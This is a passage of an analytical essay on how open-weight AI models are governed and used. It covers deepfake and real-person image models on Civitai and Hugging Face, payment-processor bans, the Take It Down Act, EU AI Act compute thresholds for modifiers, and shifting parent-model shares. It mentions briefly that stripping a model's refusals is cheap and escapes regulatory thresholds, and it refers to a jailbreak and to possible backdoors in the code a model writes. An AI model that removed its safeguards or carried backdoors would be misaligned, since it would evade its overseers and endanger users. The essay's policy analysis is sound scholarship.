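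However, the study's own table gives little support for the caption's claim of a move towards use policies, at least since 2023. The share of downloads under licences with acceptable-use policies fell from 14.5 per cent in 2023 to 9.7 per cent in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. The share under open-use licences was 54.1 per cent in 2023 and 55.1 per cent in 2025. The caption may better fit the period around 2022, when Stable Diffusion was released under a licence with use restrictions.

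### What hosting sites forbid

A site can remove a model without going to court, and its rules apply whatever licence the uploader chose. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compares the published rules of seven sites that host image models. All seven sites restrict models that imitate real people, promote hatred or infringe intellectual property. Their rules on sexual content differ. LiblibAI, for example, restricts even suggestive poses, while Hugging Face and Civitai do not.

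*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how platform rules worked for deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. It found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in about two years. Not all were for sexual images. Makers had tagged only 14.5 per cent of them "sexy", but that may be an undercount, because Civitai might have removed models with a more explicit label. Some of the people depicted were hardly celebrities, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

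The researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image models. They judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 and Hugging Face 197.

Hugging Face's policy prohibited content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", and it covered models as well as images. None of the model descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent, so nearly all 197 models probably broke the rule. Hugging Face let people report models but seemed to do little until someone did. Civitai banned portraying real people in "any mature or suggestive context", but this applied to pictures on the site and not to what a model could produce elsewhere, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample images.

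Civitai was stricter about sexual content involving children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic images of minors. This suggests that checks before publication can work, although some sites don't carry them out or do so poorly. Wang and colleagues, searching more widely in 2026, classified 1,105 models across eight sites as advertising sexual content involving minors.

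### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai closed the gap in its rules for real people only after its card payment processors objected to its content. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped makers from earning money from likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that, despite these concessions, the site would lose card payments from 23 May, so users could no longer buy the on-site currency they spent on generating images.

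Civitai banned models of real people the same month. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site attributed the decision partly to new rules in the United States and Europe. Another site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, also from 404 Media.

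This resembles what Kline and Pinch call closure by contractual power. The payment companies neither made nor used the models, but the sites needed their services. But their power had limits. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after losing its card processor, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026).

### Where the banned models went

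Users moved copies of models to Hugging Face, and many models also remained available through an archive that lists models from other sites and links to copies of their files. Wang and colleagues collected 23,947 models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one of the seven sites restricts. About 12 per cent of these were banned by their original site but still available through the archive, which publishes no content rules.

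The archive's listings jumped on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai announced its stricter rules. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where makers chose to publish. But every listing they found on the archive was copied from another site, so its operators or volunteers could have saved thousands of models at once without the makers' involvement. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, which also suggests that most makers stayed there.

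Hugging Face stored many of the archived files. The researchers traced 3,820 of them to 942 repositories and only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so a moderator searching for forbidden words would have found very little. However, Hugging Face could break many of the archive's links at once by closing a few hundred accounts.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines which models people shared on an anonymous message board where users ask for sexual images of real people and others make them. Nearly all the sexual models that users linked to were on a single archive, and 63 per cent of the models shared there had been deleted from their original site at least once. This is far above Wang and colleagues' 12 per cent, probably because the two studies counted different things. People have most reason to share an archive link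 when the original is gone, so deleted models will be overrepresented among shared links.

Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. They also found that 55.8 per cent of the 24,105 sexual images and videos on the board depicted people who were not celebrities, which makes that approach harder. Makers once needed a set of photographs to train a model of one person, which made people with many pictures online easier targets. Newer general-purpose models can start from a single photograph, so there is no model of that person for a site to ban.

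### Laws about images and laws about models

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images when they receive a complaint, but it doesn't cover the models that generate them.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened on three other forums after the House of Representatives passed the bill in April 2025 and the best-known site for sexual deepfakes closed a week later. They used posts about other kinds of pornography on each forum to estimate how much deepfake activity to expect without these two events. Deepfake activity rose above the estimate on all three forums and did not fall for a sustained period on any of them. On one forum, the rise had begun before the vote.

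The study is good evidence that users were not frightened off, but weaker evidence of the Act's eventual effect, because the data end in September 2025 and platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process that the Act requires. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the vote from that of the site's closure, which may have sent its users to the other forums.

Some governments have tried to regulate the model itself. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images. Prosecutors would need to prove what the tool was designed for, but not that anyone had published an image. The purpose is easy to prove when the maker advertises it, and harder when a general model has merely been trained on suspicious data.

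### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it, to document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. A person who modifies a model can also become a provider, with duties limited to the modification.

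The European Commission set out when this happens in guidelines published in July 2025. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A common approximation for training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a company trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is 2.4 × 10²³. To cross it by training all the weights, someone would need about 5 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempts to restore missing biology used about 300 million tokens. The same amount of training on this model would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or less than one sixteen-thousandth of the threshold.

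If modifiers can't find out how much computing the original model took, they instead use a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one in the Act's highest risk class.

The Commission chose the amount of computing used in a modification as an indicator of whether it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or risks. This spares hobbyists and small companies from paperwork meant for large developers. But removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, so almost everyone who does it falls far below the threshold, even if the result is riskier than a large, harmless fine-tune.

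The Act has another test for people who build or repurpose whole AI systems. Someone who gives a system a new purpose that counts as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider once those rules apply. This test depends on what people use the system for, so it is closer to Pinch and Bijker's view of artefacts than a count of operations is.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work better against a company with an office and a turnover than against an anonymous uploader or copies that people have already downloaded.

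The US House chairmen who reported on Chinese open-weight models in November 2026 recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models as an alternative. Contractors would then need to know what every model in their software was derived from, but model makers often don't declare this.

### Restriction or open modification

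People who favour restriction point out that the victims of a deepfake never accepted a licence or joined a hosting site. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers are responsible for creating models, but that the sites that distribute them are mainly responsible for how easily people can get them. The uploads on Civitai partly support this. One account had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted just one. Banning a few prolific uploaders would have removed many models, and occasional uploaders might not have looked for another host.

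Supporters of open modification can point to the research, translations and security work that depend on altering weights without asking permission. Broad rules also restrict much more than abuse. In Wang and colleagues' count, 17,499 of the 23,947 models were labelled for sexualised poses or props, which Hugging Face and Civitai allow, and 9,065 for infringing intellectual property, a category that includes models of cartoon characters. Many people would treat a drawing of a cartoon character differently from a fake nude of a classmate. When payment companies decide which uses are acceptable, people who make lawful adult art have no say and no obvious way to appeal.

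The two sides disagree most about general models, which have both kinds of use, and less about models that depict one identifiable person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could require uploaders to provide evidence of that person's consent before hosting such a model. This rule wouldn't affect the hobbyist who taught a model to draw a hanbok, or a hospital or a translator. But it also wouldn't cover a general model that can turn any photograph into a video, and banning those models would take them away from people who use them to animate family pictures or make films.

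## Whether the uses of a model ever settle

The dispute over general models might one day end as the bicycle's did, with nearly everyone accepting one design and one meaning. For AI models, closure could mean agreement on which parent model to build from, which file formats and tools to use, or what a model is for. People could agree on one of these without agreeing on the others.

### One leading parent after another

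Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, measured which model families people build on. They listed about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and searched Hugging Face for derivatives, using the metadata tag that names a model's parent. They counted only derivatives with a parent on the list and more than five downloads, and excluded copies merely repackaged for home computers. They calculated each family's share of each month's new derivatives.

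The French company Mistral led at first, peaking at 57 per cent in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024, soon after the company released Llama 3.1, and fell to 11 per cent by February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026.

The method misses derivatives whose makers did not name a parent, and some spam got through the filter. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the main choice as early as June 2024, but they also attribute most of that month's spike to spam and date Meta's record lead to the second half of the year. Qwen's rise more likely began with Qwen 2.5, released that September. The 69 per cent may also be a temporary high, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in the month that figure covers. A steadier figure is the 40 per cent or more that Qwen held from May 2025 onwards.

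Counts of all Qwen derivatives vary widely. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put them at 151,448, against 82,506 for Google's models. Hugging Face's figure had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) had already reported more than 300,000 in August, so the total depends on what each source counts.

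Qwen has led for longer than Mistral or Meta did. Interconnects, where Lambert and Brand work, wrote in *8 plots that explain the state of open models* at the start of 2026 that dethroning Qwen that year "looks impossible overall". But Mistral once had a majority, and Meta overtook it within months. People who make fine-tunes can change parent models fairly easily. An adapter made for the old parent won't work with a new one, but the training examples will, and collecting those is often the laborious part.

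People who only run models switch even faster. Lambert and Brand also obtained figures from OpenRouter, where changing models can be as simple as changing a name in a request. The figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month. Meta's share of the tokens fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning that no Llama model made the list. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6 per cent in June 2025 to 31.1 per cent the following January. By then, a model that Xiaomi had released in December had 27.2 per cent.

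Which model leads also depends on the size of the model and the group of users. DeepSeek accounted for 47 per cent of downloads of the very largest models in Lambert and Brand's data, while Qwen led among small ones. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* reports that 1.92 per cent of AI papers posted between July and late August 2026 mentioned Llama in the title or abstract, and 1.30 per cent mentioned Qwen. A paper can mention a model without using it, but researchers evidently haven't dropped Llama as quickly as fine-tuners have.

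Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes Lambert's view that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese. They include companies that would run the model on their own premises and know that weights can't send anything back to their maker. Because these companies still have a problem with Qwen, it could still lose its large lead, and its dominance doesn't amount to closure.

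### Agreement on formats and tools

A design can stay settled even when the leading maker changes. Many firms made the safety bicycle, and its design stayed settled when one firm outsold another. Mistral, Llama and Qwen models likewise share a general design, the transformer, and people run and modify them with much the same software.

Pinch and Bijker judged how settled a design was by how much a writer had to explain when naming it. Lambert and Brand mention the file formats GGUF (llama.cpp's) and MLX (Apple's) without explaining them, but they explain what they mean by an "open" model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) also explains the term. It warns that open weights are not the same as open source and finds that none of 16 notable releases meets the full definition of open source. By this test the file formats are more settled than the word "open". Lambert and Brand write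 for specialists, though, and a newspaper would have to explain all three terms.

Kline and Pinch point out that closure need not eliminate every rival, and give the example of jets and propeller planes. The GGUF and MLX formats coexist in a similar way, since the choice between them depends largely on what computer someone owns.

Agreement on tools may even make agreement on a parent model less likely. Rosen describes something similar in the history of the mountain bike. Riders in Marin County, California, built the first ones in the 1970s from old Schwinn children's bicycles. In late 1982 two component makers, Shimano and SunTour, introduced matched sets of mountain bike parts, which one early builder credited with making mass production possible. But manufacturers kept changing the frame angles gradually every year until about 1989, when a versatile compromise seemed to have won. Some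 then reopened the question by deciding that the angles should depend on the rider's size.

Rosen concludes that the mountain bike "will never stabilize definitively", because its makers compete by constantly bringing out something new. AI developers compete in much the same way. Shared tools make each new parent model easier to adopt, because once a program can load one company's model, supporting the next usually takes little work.

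Shared tools also give power to the people who prepare models for them. According to Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised models and versions ready for fine-tuning. As with the redistributors of models with refusals removed, many people rely on a few accounts they may never have thought about.

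### Agreement on a purpose

Some models have a settled purpose. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, which helps with searching documents. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes, according to baeke.info's (2026) summary of Hugging Face's summer report. None of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Lambert and Brand warn that automated software tests inflate download counts, especially for small models. Still, programmers seem to treat this model as a standard part, and few people praise or dispute it.

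General language models have no such agreed purpose. Prell (2009), in *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, distinguishes stabilisation, in which members of one group come to share a view of an artefact, from closure, which happens between groups. Role-players have largely stabilised their idea of a good model, and so have companies that want cheap customer support, but the two groups' ideas have not moved any closer together. The family resemblance among derivatives shows that many makers want similar changes, but makers who all prefer English may still disagree about whether a model should write horror or summarise complaints.

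These groups have little need to agree. By the mid-1890s, riders who still preferred a high-wheeler would have struggled to buy a new one, because makers had switched to other designs. But people who use open-weight models can keep an old one or make their own. Two of the projects Mozilla cites don't have to win over anyone else's users. In one, a New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for the Māori language, and in the other, a model diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a farmer's phone without a signal.

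A product's uses can also remain unsettled after its design has settled. Rosen notes that most mountain bikes are ridden on city streets, although the first ones were for racing down Mount Tamalpais. Similarly, farmers found new uses for cars without changing the layout of the ordinary car. If general models have reached any closure, it is of this kind, with broad agreement on how to build and run them but very little on what they are for.

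### Who the groups are, and who is missing

Rosen objects that Pinch and Bijker describe the relevant groups in their framework too thinly. They treat women and elderly men as decisive in the history of the bicycle, but do not say how many of them cycled or what class they came from. Research on AI models has the same gap. OpenRouter's data show how much people use open-weight models for role-play, but not who these people are, how old they are or what else they do with a model.

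Rosen adds that manufacturers help create the groups they sell to. Bicycle catalogues from 1992 sorted customers into larger riders, smaller riders, racers and recreational riders, with suitable frames for each. AI developers do something similar when they choose which model sizes to release. A third of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data went to models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a range in which Meta, Mistral and Alibaba had all released popular models. Home users who share tips about 8-billion-weight models are a real group, but they might have formed around another size if developers had offered one.

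In 1993, Langdon Winner objected that the framework leaves out some people and that researchers who use it neglect some consequences. Kline and Pinch replied that members of a group usually share more than the meaning they give a technology. The women who saw the high-wheeler as unsafe, for example, shared their gender as well as that view. A historian who expects a society to push women or African Americans aside can therefore look for them from the start, even if nobody at the time mentioned them.

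Kline and Pinch's reply only partly works for deepfakes. Nearly all the models of identifiable people that Hawkins and colleagues found depicted women, so a researcher who began by asking about women would soon find the problem. But many of these women probably don't know that a model of them exists. They can't attach a meaning to something they have never heard of, so they still don't count as a relevant social group under the definition.

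Winner's complaint about consequences is harder to answer. The framework can describe how some people see a model with its refusals removed as a neutral tool and others as a hazard, but it can't measure how much the model would help someone planning an attack. That takes technical tests, such as the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

### Who has the power to close a dispute

Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman argue in *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002) that the framework shows that one group's meaning won but doesn't explain why that group was able to prevail. They want researchers to examine money, political influence, and the rules about who takes part. In one of their examples, lamp makers and electricity companies settled on a bright fluorescent lamp that kept electricity sales up, although a more efficient design would have saved customers money. The lamp makers needed the electricity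 companies' help to promote any new lamp. Customers had no say because they were scattered and uninformed.

Prell reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 37 people involved in Connected Kids, a website about services for young people in Troy, New York. Access to resources, more than any shared idea of the website, put certain people in charge and steered the project. For instance, one foundation wanted to see a prototype before it would pay, so the organisers had to plan for one.

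The evidence on AI models supports this objection. Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies, whose services it needed. Thousands of scattered users could not make OpenAI keep GPT-4o. What each group thought a model was for would not explain either outcome.

People who build on open weights are in a stronger position because they can change suppliers. Klein and Kleinman note that business customers gain influence over a technology when they have other developers to turn to. Fine-tuners used this influence when they switched from Llama to Qwen. But they still depend on somebody to pay for new base models. According to baeke.info's summary, Hugging Face attributes Qwen's position to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and a permissive licence. Fortune reports that Alibaba has released more than 460 models, which no group of hobbyists could match.

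Klein and Kleinman also point out an inconsistency in Kline and Pinch, who explain the failure of the campaign against cars by saying that the car's advantages became "all too clear cut". The framework was supposed to replace explanations of this kind, since an advantage is always an advantage to somebody. The claim that Qwen won because it was better has the same problem, because it leaves out whom Qwen was better for.

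### Designing for more than one meaning

In *Interpretive Flexibility in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, Viard, Gornet and Delarue (2023) propose that researchers build interpretive flexibility into AI systems instead of only describing it afterwards. They fear that closure will otherwise follow existing divisions of power, as it does when developers have plenty of data in English and little in most other languages.

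They identify three beliefs that stand in the way: that AI is a purely technical matter, that flexibility is a job for whoever deploys a system, and that flexible models would be too complicated. They answer the last with an example from the mathematics of networks. A program that sorts the people in a social network into communities puts each person in exactly one. If the program instead sorts the ties between people, a woman can belong to both a family community, through her tie to her brother, and a work community, through her tie to a colleague. Programs that do this already exist, so changing what a program sorts can allow several answers without requiring an impossible amount of computing.

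Sorting uses rather than models could also improve how people classify AI. A registry that sorts models has to label a model that doesn't refuse requests as either a security tool or a hazard. A registry that sorted uses could record both security testing and harmful uses, and could restrict the harmful ones without banning the testing, at least for uses it can observe.

Viard and colleagues offer a short proposal and no experiment, and they don't say how a designer should choose which meanings to make room for. Open weights are already about as flexible as a design can be. A hobbyist can use them to teach a model to draw a hanbok, and somebody else can train one on a classmate's photographs. OpenAI's Model Spec is more selective, since users can change its defaults but not its hard rules. Deciding what users can change is an exercise of power. Viard and colleagues want designers to think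 about that power, but flexibility alone doesn't remove it.

### What incentives and copying costs leave out

Cost, quality and availability can explain much of the evidence without any sociology. Training a good parent model costs far more than copying or altering one, so a few companies make parent models and many people make derivatives. People switch when a better or cheaper parent model appears, and copies survive when a site deletes the original. This account explains the rise of Qwen and the decline of Llama at least as well as interpretive flexibility does.

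It doesn't explain what people count as better. A company that refuses to run Chinese weights on its own servers gives up a cheap and capable model. An economist could treat the refusal as a response to risk, but would first have to find out what the company feared. Willison mentions backdoors in the code a model writes and the indirect influence of Chinese values. Neither appears in a price list or an ordinary benchmark. Likewise, knowing the cost of the Fable 5 jailbreak would not have settled whether Anthropic's test or the government's was right.

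The framework also distinguishes the end of a dispute from the disappearance of a product. OpenAI said that few people still chose GPT-4o when it decided to retire the model. The campaigners kept posting after the model was gone, so the dispute continued despite the low demand and the model's removal.
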